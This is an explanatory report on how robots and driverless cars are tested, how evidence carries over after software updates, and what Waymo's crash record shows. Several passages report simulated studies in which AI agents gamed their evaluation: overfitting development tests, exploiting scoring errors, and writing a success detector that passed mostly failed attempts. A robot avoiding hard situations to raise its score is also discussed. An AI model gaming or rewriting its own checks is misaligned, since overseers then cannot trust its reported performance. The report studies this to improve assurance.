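(The coverage figures for the random tests and the evolutionary search are averages over four runs of 4,603 tests each.)

The evolutionary search repeatedly altered and recombined promising tests. It found all seven kinds of failure while covering the fewest cells, whereas testing every cell once missed four kinds. But the search had an advantage, because the researchers used earlier results to direct it towards risky positions and it ran more than three times as many tests as the cell-by-cell method. It also found one of the seven kinds only once.

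The same controller failed 3.4% of the random tests of feasible angles and depths, 5.1% of the random tests of x, y and z positions, and 89% of the tests in the evolutionary search. These percentages don't estimate the failure rate in surgery, because none of the methods chose starting positions in proportion to how often they would occur there.

### From staged dangers to a failure rate

Importance sampling can estimate how often failures occur in normal conditions from tests that are deliberately more dangerous. This suits the approach to testing driverless cars that *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes, which is to estimate the probability that a measure of safety falls below a set limit in normal traffic. The paper uses this probability instead of a test for correct behaviour because correct behaviour is hard to define, for example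 when a car could run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out importance sampling in four steps. Engineers start from how often each situation occurs in reality and design a more dangerous mix. They draw tests from that mix, record which ones end in a crash, and finally reweight the crashes to obtain the rate in normal traffic. For n tests, the estimate is

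(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of situation xᵢ in reality, and q is its probability in the tests.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a driverless car on one trip in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian 10% of the time. A cyclist runs a red light on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the cyclist 40% of the time. The engineers run 1,000 simulated trips in which both events are far more common:

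| Situation | Share of real trips | Share of tests | Weight (p/q) | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 99.89% | 25% | about 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Cyclist runs a red light | 0.01% | 25% | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.04 |

The weighted crashes add up to 0.14, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00014 crashes per trip, or 14 in 100,000. Without the weights, the car would appear to crash on 15% of trips, and the cyclist would appear to be the bigger problem, although pedestrians account for most of the real risk. Ordinary simulation would need more than a million trips to produce 150 crashes.

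The method is unreliable when the engineers are wrong about what is dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes on one in 1,000 trips when nothing unusual happens, perhaps because it misreads a shadow. The true rate is then about 0.00114 crashes per trip. But with only 250 tests of such ordinary trips, there is a 78% chance that none produces this crash, and the estimate would typically stay near 0.00014, about an eighth of the true rate. If one did crash, its weight of about 4 would raise the estimate to around 0.0041, more than three times the true rate.

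Engineers usually use an approximate model of the car to choose which situations to stage. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that if the real car has weaknesses the model lacks, the tests will rarely expose them, and the estimated crash rate may be too low. They combine several approximate models and adjust the mix as results arrive. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than relying on one model, but it can still miss a weakness that none of the models share.

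Long drives cause a further difficulty because the weights can vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. Other road users make thousands of small decisions, and each one whose probability the engineers change multiplies the weight by another ratio. If a run included 100 decisions that the engineers had made twice as likely as in reality, its weight would be about one in 10³⁰. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a remedy, which is to change only the critical decisions and leave the rest at their natural frequencies.

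### Accelerated driving tests

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues combined this remedy with reinforcement learning in a 2023 study in Nature. They removed the long stretches of driving data in which everyone behaves as expected, then used the rest to train virtual drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They tested a real car on an urban and a highway track, surrounded by this virtual traffic, and estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) puts the reduction in test miles at 99.99%.

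If the same reduction applied to deaths, the 275 million test miles needed to show that a vehicle matches human drivers would fall to 27,500. But the result would be valid only if the virtual drivers caused fatal situations as often as real drivers do, and that is hardest to check for fatal crashes because records of them are so scarce.

Liu, Wang and colleagues have since applied the approach to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). They first checked their simulated traffic against Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded rate of 3.00. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

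Autoware was an easy case because it crashed once every 330 miles, so even ordinary simulated traffic would soon have produced crashes. Acceleration is much more valuable for a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver or safer, but such a car's weaknesses are also harder to guess in advance.

The laps exposed faults that a tester would be unlikely to list. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. The car also failed to yield to aggressive drivers when it had right of way, and they hit it. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light.

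A separate set of planned scenarios revealed more basic weaknesses. Autoware passed the tests for 6 of 14 driving skills. It never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but it hit 79% of those who crossed elsewhere.

### Why a simulator can mislead

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, both in simulation and in a real car on a test track, so it never had to recognise them from camera or laser data. The crash rate therefore measures the car's decisions, not its ability to notice a pedestrian in the dark. Adding simulated sensors would help only if their errors resembled real ones, including those caused by glare, dirt on the lens and reflections from wet roads.

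Robots that handle objects also depend on contact, which is hard to simulate. A finger can push an object but not pull it, and the equations of motion change whenever the two touch or separate. Abuelsamen cites a textbook case of a rod sliding on rough ground, where the equations sometimes have no consistent solution and sometimes have several. Simulators use approximations that can let solid objects overlap slightly, so a simulated hand may hold a cup partly because its fingers have sunk into the cup.

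Soft objects add many more unknowns. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but describing a crumpled towel may take thousands, and each part of the cloth pulls on its neighbours.

People are even harder to simulate. A simulator can copy how drivers behaved in recorded traffic, but drivers may behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel. Liu and colleagues say that reproducing human behaviour over long periods remains a significant challenge. In a home, someone may step back from a robot arm, reach past it or grab it, and the manufacturer has few recordings of such encounters before its robots are in use.

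Even two simulators can give very different results for the same model. Kim trained GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on recordings from LIBERO. The model passed 97.65% of LIBERO's tests but none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios, which run in a different simulator. Kim attributes this to differences in the images, physics and objects. A scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, so Kim argues that the test software was not at fault. But a scripted controller probably wouldn't reveal a fault in the camera feed or in the code that converts the model's outputs into arm movements. The comparison also doesn't show which score is closer to the model's performance on a real arm.

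### Correcting a simulator with real trials

If a simulator's errors are consistent, a maker can measure them and subtract them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a matching simulation. In its simplest form, the calculation is

real performance ≈ average of many simulated trials + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

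Suppose a robot averages 60% in 60 real trials and 70% in simulations of the same trials. The simulator overestimates performance by 10 points. If the robot then averages 72% in 700 further simulations, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

This improves on the real trials alone only if the simulator can tell which trials will go well. If real and simulated scores vary equally, with variance σ², and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

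2σ² × (1 − ρ)

The real scores have variance σ², so the difference varies less than they do only when ρ is above 0.5. When ρ is below 0.5, a maker can estimate performance more precisely from the real scores alone.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired evaluations at a time. They scored partial successes as well as complete ones.

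| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows concern the same policy, robot and simulator. The simulator predicted trouble at the hardest starting position, but not which trials from the easier positions would fail. A maker therefore has to measure the correlation again for each policy and set of conditions.

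Running more simulations helps only up to a point, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs. For π₀ with four starting positions, the gain levelled off after about 500 extra simulations. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a separate online collection and removed kinds with no real counterpart, so the assumption holds only approximately.

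A saving of a quarter is useful to a laboratory that measures success rates between 20% and 90%, but much less useful for studying very rare injuries. Sixty pairs would almost certainly include no real injury, so they could not show whether the simulator produces injuries too often or too seldom. Paired trials can still check quantities that can be measured every time, such as stopping distances and grip forces, and an estimate of rare harm may depend on these.

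### Simulators learned from video

Building a conventional simulation takes a lot of work because someone has to model the objects, set their friction and match the lighting. A learned video simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. A tester can start it from a photograph or a written description, and the policy then acts on the predicted images as if they were real. Testers can therefore try a policy in a new kitchen much more quickly.

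Badithela and colleagues report growing evidence that simulators, including video models, can rank policies or conditions in roughly the same order as real trials. That helps a developer choose between two versions of a policy even if the predicted success rates are wrong. But video models can invent events, and they still struggle to reproduce real physics. A cup might pass through a gripper or appear in the robot's hand after a missed grasp, and the tester would record a success. Paired trials could correct the average effect of such errors if the video model's predictions correlate well enough with real results. Badithela and colleagues say researchers should now measure that correlation.

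### Hazards outside the search

All these methods search only the possibilities that someone has built into them. Jiang and colleagues vary where the needle starts, so their search cannot find a failure that happens because the patient moves. ROBOGATE varies the object and the obstacles around it but includes no people. Liu and colleagues could not have found a pedestrian whom Autoware's cameras would miss, however many laps they ran.

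Importance sampling can't correct for situations that the tests leave out. A situation with zero probability in the tests contributes nothing to the estimate, however common it is in reality. More runs would then narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Learned video simulators may widen the search because they can produce scenes that nobody modelled by hand. But they learn from recordings, so their predictions are least reliable for events the recordings don't include. Once a robot has met a hazard in service, developers can add it to the simulator and search for variations of it, but before then they have to think of the hazard themselves.

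## What happens to test evidence when the robot changes?

When a search turns up a failure, the maker usually fixes it, but nobody has tested the fixed robot yet. The earlier trials, simulations and failure-free hours all come from the version before the fix. The maker can reuse some of that evidence, but how much depends on what changed and on how sure the maker can be that the change did no harm.

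### How behaviour changes after testing

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on robots that keep improving in service and lists five parts of a humanoid that can change: its policy, perception, memory, task planning and body. Most humanoids today ship with a fixed policy, so their software changes only when the maker releases a new version. If the maker trains the new policy on recordings from robots in service, a fault in that policy can reach the whole fleet in one update.

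Some researchers let each robot keep learning as it works. Nguyen and colleagues cite EVOLVE-VLA, a method that does this for vision-language-action models. On unfamiliar tasks it reached 20.8% success, compared with 0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Two robots of the same model that learn this way may behave differently after a month, which would make a test of one weak evidence about the other.

A robot's memory can have a similar effect even if its policy stays fixed. In *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) point out that adaptive software may behave differently in the same conditions, depending on its past. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of software agents whose safety training gradually weakened as they accumulated memories they had created.

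Hardware changes too: joints wear, and a replacement camera may sit at a slightly different angle. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new gripper. The robot's general strategy for a failed grasp (let go, back off, try again) may still work, but the force limit set for the old gripper may be wrong.

A robot can touch people more often even if its software and hardware stay the same, because people change how they behave around it. Suppose a warehouse robot touches someone once in every million close passes. New staff keep their distance, so there are ten close passes an hour and one contact every 100,000 hours on average. A few months later, staff have come to expect the robot to stop, and they cut in front of it 30 times an hour. Contacts now happen about every 33,000 hours.

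### Why old tests lose their force

The simplest problem is that the tests were run on a version of the robot that no longer exists. Even a change that looks harmless can invalidate an earlier test. Luo and colleagues discuss the scaling that converts a policy's outputs into physical movements. Developers often recalculate this scaling when they add training data. Suppose an output of 1 used to mean 0.5 metres per second and now means 0.8. A safety rule that caps the output at 0.5 passed its tests when that cap limited the arm to 0.25 metres per second, but the same rule now lets the arm reach 0.4.

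A test also becomes less informative when developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 candidate policies that all have a true success rate of 90%, and give each one 200 trials. By luck alone, the best candidate will score about 94%. If the developers release that candidate and report its score, they overstate its reliability by about four points. The usual remedy is to test the chosen policy again on new trials.

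The effect can be much larger when an automated system does the tuning. In RLE-Bench, a simulated benchmark cited by Luo and colleagues, AI coding agents revised robot software and could check their progress on development tests. The agents' scores fell by 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden tests with altered conditions. In another simulated study, an agent added skills to a robot over 123 rounds. Its changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task, partly because the agent had learned to exploit errors in the scoring.

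Finally, a robot's actions affect what it encounters next. Gao and colleagues note that a reach may hide an object from the camera, while a small push may reveal how the object responds to force. A maker therefore can't fully test a new policy by replaying recordings from the old one. If the old policy approached a cup from the right and the new one approaches from the left, the recording lacks the images the new policy would have received after its first movement. It also can't show whether a child standing on the left would have stepped back.

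This matters most for robots that have some choice over their tasks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a robot could earn a misleadingly high score by avoiding situations where it is likely to fail. A home robot that learned to leave glasses on the table would break fewer per hour, even if its grip had not improved.

### Letting the tests change too

In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018), computer scientists from LMU Munich and Siemens argued that every step of testing must adapt along with the system. Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues developed this idea in *The scenario coevolution paradigm* (2020). They define a scenario as a record of a situation, the system's behaviour in it, whether that behaviour met the goal, and its score. Developers keep a growing set of scenarios. As the system improves, a person or a search program looks for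 harder ones, the developers train the system on them, and the search starts again.

Gabor and colleagues require a new set of test scenarios to be at least as hard as the old one. For every old scenario, the new set must contain one in which it is at least as hard to meet the goal and to score well. The simplest way to satisfy this is to keep the old scenarios and add to them, which also protects abilities the system has already gained. They had earlier tried the approach on a simulated agent moving around a small factory, using an evolutionary algorithm to produce the scenarios. The agent learned more for the same amount of computing than it did without the changing tests.

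That experiment concerned training, and a robot maker also needs to compare versions. Suppose version 1 passes 90 of 100 scenarios. The testers then add 100 harder ones, and version 2 passes 160 of the 200:

| | Old 100 scenarios | New 100 scenarios | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90% | not run | – |
| Version 2 | 95% | 65% | 80% |

The overall score has dropped from 90% to 80%, although version 2 did better on the old scenarios. To find out whether it is also better on the new ones, the testers have to run version 1 on them. If version 1 passes only 40 of the new ones, its overall score is 65%, and version 2 is clearly better on this set. The maker therefore needs to keep old versions, and any hardware they require, in working order.

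The testers chose the scenarios for their difficulty, so the maker still needs a separate random sample of ordinary use to estimate how often the robot would succeed in service. Mandrioli and Maggio propose testing adaptive software under randomly chosen conditions and reporting a limit such as "recovers within 42 seconds in 97% of cases", with a level of confidence. Their method needs few assumptions about how the conditions vary, but the sample must represent real use. If the robot has a memory, the testers must therefore sample histories as well as scenes. For example, they might load the memories of 50 robots that have worked in different homes instead of starting every trial with a blank memory.

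The scoring may have to change as well. Luo and colleagues describe an early grasping policy that mostly misses its object, so a sensor that detects lifting is enough to score it. A later policy lifts the object quickly but squeezes it hard enough to cause damage, and the same sensor records a success. Adding a force measurement brings the score closer to what the developers wanted. They recommend keeping some examples fixed across every version of the scoring and recording which version produced each score, because otherwise a better robot can appear worse when the scoring becomes stricter.

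### A new version every six weeks

Frequent releases make claims about rare events especially hard to support. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week would need about 69 weeks on one version of the software to drive that far.

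Now suppose the company releases a new version every six weeks. Each version drives 24 million miles, and a clean record over that distance supports only a limit of

3 / 24,000,000 = 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles

or more than 11 times the human rate. To reach 275 million miles on each version, the company would need a fleet that drives 46 million miles a week.

If the company combines the miles from all versions, it reaches its 275 million clean miles after 69 weeks, spread over 12 versions. But this record limits only the average death rate across those versions, weighted by how far each one drove. The combined record would be just as likely if the first 11 versions were nearly perfect and the latest killed 12.5 people per 100 million miles as it would be if every version matched human drivers. Without some reason to think that the latest version resembles the earlier ones, their miles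 provide no evidence about its safety.

Six weeks is long enough to learn about harms more common than deaths, such as injuries. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, there would be about 18 injuries in 24 million miles. A version with half that rate would have a 78% chance of recording 11 or fewer, few enough to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers. A company can check each release against injuries and crashes, and it will usually notice if a release makes them much more frequent. It still has to argue separately that deaths have not become more common.

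Household robots have the same difficulty. The fleet of 10,000 needed 750 days to support a limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. In six weeks it would collect 1.68 million hours, which would support a limit of one in 560,000 hours if there were no dangerous failures.

### How much the old miles are worth

Test miles from before a change can count in part. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a car, or to one car in two cities. The method uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Here, the assessor states a confidence θ that the old version meets the engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one.

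In the worst case, there are three possibilities:

- Both versions only just meet the goal. This has probability φ + θ − 1.
- Both are only as safe as human drivers. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is almost perfect, but the new one is only as safe as human drivers. This has probability 1 − φ.

Let ε be the goal, p the human death rate, and a and b the miles that the old and new versions have driven without a death. The odds that the new version is safe enough are then approximately

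(φ + θ − 1) × e^(−ε(a + b)) / [(1 − θ) × e^(−p(a + b)) + (1 − φ) × e^(−pb)]

The old version's miles, a, appear in the term for both versions being bad, so a clean record makes that possibility less likely. They do not appear in the last term, which covers an excellent old version spoiled by the update. Only miles on the new version can rule out that case, however far the old version drives.

With θ at 90%, the old version needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence, which would take the imaginary fleet 17 weeks. The table shows how much further the new version must then drive to reach the same confidence.

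| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Weeks for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 |
| 95% | 73 million | 18 |
| 90% | 117 million | 29 |
| 80% | 177 million | 44 |

(Zhao and colleagues work out the cases of 100%, 99% and 80%, and give about 170 million miles for the last. The other figures follow from their formula.)

If the company is 99% sure that the update did no harm, it can just about keep to its six-week schedule. At 95%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did when it started with no record. This is because the old version began with a 90% chance of meeting the engineering goal, whereas the assessor has not directly estimated the new version's chance. If the company's design evidence justifies the same 90% for the new version, the company can start afresh, and the new version needs 69 million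 miles. The old record therefore saves driving only when the company is more than about 95% sure that the update did no harm.

More miles on the old version can even raise the requirement for the new one. With φ at 80%, this happens once the old version has driven about 360 million clean miles. A record that long starts to suggest that the old version was almost perfect, and in the worst case an almost perfect old version is paired with a bad new one. An assessor who finds that combination implausible can build that judgment into the prior, but has to justify it.

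Doubts about safety also accumulate with each update. If each of 12 updates has an independent 1% chance of making the car more dangerous, there is an 11% chance that at least one did.

The same question arises when a car moves to another city with its software unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting a weighted share of the earlier miles. With a weight of 30%, for instance, 100 million clean miles in a dry, flat city would count as 30 million in a snowy one. Others can check this calculation, which makes it better than counting all the miles or none without saying so. But someone has to justify the 30%, and the number of miles driven in the dry city doesn't help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes related methods that either assume the car has improved or rely on prior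 confidence that it has no faults.

### Updates that gain one skill and lose another

The natural way to gain confidence in an update is regression testing, which means rerunning the tests the old version passed. For ordinary software this is quick, and one run per test is often enough, but a robot that succeeds only some of the time needs many trials. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 95% to 90% requires roughly 430 trials of each version. Even if the old results are on file, a robot with 30 skills needs about 13,000 new trials per release. At five minutes each, these would take ten robots four and a half days, running continuously. Testing 30 skills at the usual 5% error level will also produce one or two false alarms per release, even if nothing has changed.

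Those trials are worthwhile because experiments show that updates sometimes damage existing skills. In the LIBERO simulations, robots learned a series of tasks one after another. Nguyen and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning, with no protection for earlier skills, could beat methods designed for lifelong learning at picking up new tasks, but the same updates made it worse than those methods at retaining old ones.

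Luo and colleagues cite more recent simulated tests in which large pretrained models forgot far less than small models trained from scratch. Mixing recordings of old tasks into the new training sometimes prevented forgetting entirely, and skills that seemed lost came back quickly with a little fine-tuning. Forgetting may therefore become a smaller problem as models grow. But the maker has to notice that a skill is lost before restoring it, and a customer may notice first.

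An update can also appear to improve a robot on one measure while making it worse on another. Luo and colleagues describe a project called PlayWorld, in which a policy practised inside a learned video simulator. With prolonged training, its simulated score kept rising while its success on the real robot fell, because the policy had adapted to small errors in the simulator. Toyota's model, which became much worse at turning over a cup after fine-tuning, is another example.

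All these experiments measured task success, so they don't show how often an update that improves a robot's work also makes it more dangerous to people nearby. Regression tests of 430 trials wouldn't reveal that either, though they can catch a skill that has clearly deteriorated. To detect rare harm, testers would have to repeat the searches for failures that they ran on the old version, and check quantities they can measure in every trial, such as stopping distance.

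### Freezing the robot between releases

A maker can limit the problem by separating learning from use. The robots record their experience but do not change their policies. The maker trains a candidate version, tests it, and releases it only if it passes. Gao and colleagues add that releasing a version does not put it into operation on every robot, so the fleet's records must show which version was running at the time of each event. Between releases, evidence accumulates about a fixed policy, although memories and people's habits continue to change and parts continue to wear.

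Luo and colleagues cite some evidence that it helps to accept a change only after confirming that it improves the robot. In one simulated study, an AI agent repeatedly revised the software around a robot's policy. When the researchers accepted every revision, the robot got worse within a few rounds. When they accepted only revisions that beat the current version, success on held-out tasks rose from 51% to 67%, with 100 trials per round. In another simulated comparison, a system that adopted a fine-tuned policy only after confirming an improvement reached 73.8% success, compared with 65.8% for fine-tuning on a fixed schedule.

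Rules for accepting updates can also be too strict. Ma and Wu, whose work Luo and colleagues also describe, tried several such rules on a simple artificial pushing task. With 2,000 trials at each stage, a very cautious rule rejected every update and a less cautious one accepted 31.6% of them. In separate runs, accepting every update produced better learning than either rule. This was a toy problem with no danger to anyone, and the result doesn't contradict the other studies, but it does illustrate how caution can hold back learning. Rejecting a fix because the maker can't prove it is safe also leaves a known fault in the robot, which may not be the safer choice.

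Overall success is also not enough to judge an update. An update that fixes 50 rare failures and introduces 10 new ones reduces the total, but it is unacceptable if one of the new failures is a collision with a person. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that an update must not worsen any of a protected list of safety-critical skills, even if it improves others. They know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule. They would first limit how much a single update can change the robot and test the update in simulation, then check the protected skills, and finally check that the robot's goals still match what its operators want. People could still pause the learning or restore an earlier version.

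All this assumes that an update can't interfere with the tests used to judge it. In a simulated project called SEAR, an AI agent wrote and saved its own program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program passed, about 91% had actually failed. That run ended with 4.6% success, while two similar runs without the faulty program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. This happened without anyone intending to cheat. Luo and colleagues conclude that the learning system must not be able to rewrite the tests used to decide whether its updates go ahead.

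Restoring an earlier version also has limits. The old policy may not work with a newer memory format or a replacement gripper, so the maker has to keep whole sets of compatible components. Luo and colleagues also point out that restoring software can't repair an object the robot has crushed.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have tackled a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a device that uses machine learning submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and how they could affect safety. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan needs a fresh review.

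A comparable plan for a warehouse robot might allow retraining on new kinds of box if the robot lifts them successfully in 99% of 1,000 new trials and its speed and force limits stay the same. This would suit a narrow job with a stable list of hazards. The plan assumes that the maker can foresee the changes, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in advance every change that a self-improving humanoid might make. It also assumes that the agreed tests would expose any harm the changes cause. A hospital can test each version of its X-ray software on a stored set of scans with known diagnoses, but a stored set of examples can't fully test a robot's policy, because the policy acts on the world.

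### Keeping the safety case open

A safety case written before release can go out of date with every update. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers still maintain these cases largely by hand, which is very expensive and leads to frequent errors, and that they tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects.

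Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking each claim in the case to its evidence and to a monitor on the working robot. Their example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down above one dose rate, halts above a higher one, and abandons the patrol if its battery runs low. Suppose one claim is that the battery will last for a full patrol, and the engineers require at least 95% confidence in it. If records from the robot lower that confidence below 95%, the claim is reopened and someone has to review it.

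After a software update, the engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. A new route planner, for example, might leave the battery's test results valid, invalidate the proof that the robot stays out of forbidden areas, and leave the patrol time uncertain. The engineers then replace the missing evidence, prioritizing by how much each claim matters for safety and how expensive its evidence is. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before release, and the nuclear robot scenario is illustrative.

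Automation can greatly reduce the work of renewing evidence where the software is suitable. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents tools that turn written requirements into mathematical statements, check them against a model of the robot's control software, and insert the results into the safety case. When the software changes, the tools can repeat the process automatically. When the requirements change, a person has to restate them in a restricted form of English. One of the paper's test cases is a robot that removes screws and adapts when it encounters a new type of screw.

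These tools check state machines, which are explicit lists of modes and the conditions for moving between them. No one can write such a model for a policy with billions of parameters. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest dividing the robot into components, each with a contract stating what it needs and what it must deliver. If a new vision component still meets its contract, engineers need to recheck only that component. A single network that turns images directly into movements has no such internal boundaries, so retraining it potentially affects every claim that depends on the robot's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues prefer the network to produce an explicit description of the scene, which simpler software then uses to decide what to do. This makes updates easier to check, but if the network leaves a pedestrian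 out of the description, the software can't take that pedestrian into account.

Operating data can update a safety case only on events that the monitors detect. A year of operation without an alarm may mean that the robot is safe, or that the monitors don't measure what would reveal a problem.

### Certifying the process of change

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that certifying a self-improving humanoid means certifying a process that can produce new behaviour, and that existing assurance methods do not fit this task. Robot safety standards assume that behaviour is fixed before release. There is no agreed way to recertify a robot as it changes or to audit a change afterwards. Audits would be easier if changes stayed in readable code or small add-on modules, as the survey finds they do in many recent systems. A record of the change is also needed to decide who is responsible if the robot hurts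 someone.

An assessor would have to measure the robot repeatedly over its working life to judge such a process. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures: how quickly the robot recovers after a change in its surroundings or body, how much of its earlier skill it loses, how much useful work it misses while adapting, and how often an update breaks a safety limit. They found no benchmark that tests all of this on humanoids. Luo and colleagues, who looked at robots more broadly, found that researchers had validated safeguards only in narrow settings. Nobody had yet shown that such safeguards keep working over several generations of a robot that revises its own way of learning.

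Certifying the process also runs into the problem of small numbers, because each release is only one trial of the process. To show from the company's record alone that fewer than 1% of its updates make the car more dangerous, the assessor would need about 300 releases in a row without a harmful one, which would take 35 years at one release every six weeks. The assessor would also have to recognise any harmful release, but a version with twice the death rate of human drivers would still have about a 60% chance of driving its 24 million miles without killing anyone.

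## What have robots in service revealed that testing missed?

Driverless taxis are the only robots that have worked among the public, with no supervisor on board, for long enough to build a large safety record. Alphabet's Waymo has the largest such record in the United States. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but they have repeated a few dangerous mistakes, sometimes after Waymo had released a fix.

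### 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its crash record and compares it with that of human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
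| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. They also imply three crashes causing serious injury or death, instead of about 58. Because three is a small number, the true reduction in these serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a large improvement.

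Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too little for a useful comparison. It counts the number of vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

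Dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city in the human benchmark by its share of Waymo's own mileage. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers don't report roughly 32% of them to the police, whereas a driverless-car company must report every injury crash it knows of to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. This correction favors Waymo, but the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

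The benchmark includes every human driver, whether drunk, distracted or in an old car without modern safety features. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymos replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles, that partly addresses this. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, though people crash more per mile late at night.

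The figures combine every version of Waymo's software, so they can't rule out that the latest one is worse than average. Waymo combines them because splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a reliable comparison.

### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, explains that the researchers accounted for unreported crashes by adjusting the Waymo count rather than the human rate. They read the description of each Waymo incident and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the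 police, which left 64 driverless incidents.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes one counts. The study also isn't fully independent of Waymo. TechSpot points out that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so the researchers had to rely on the mileage Waymo chose to share.

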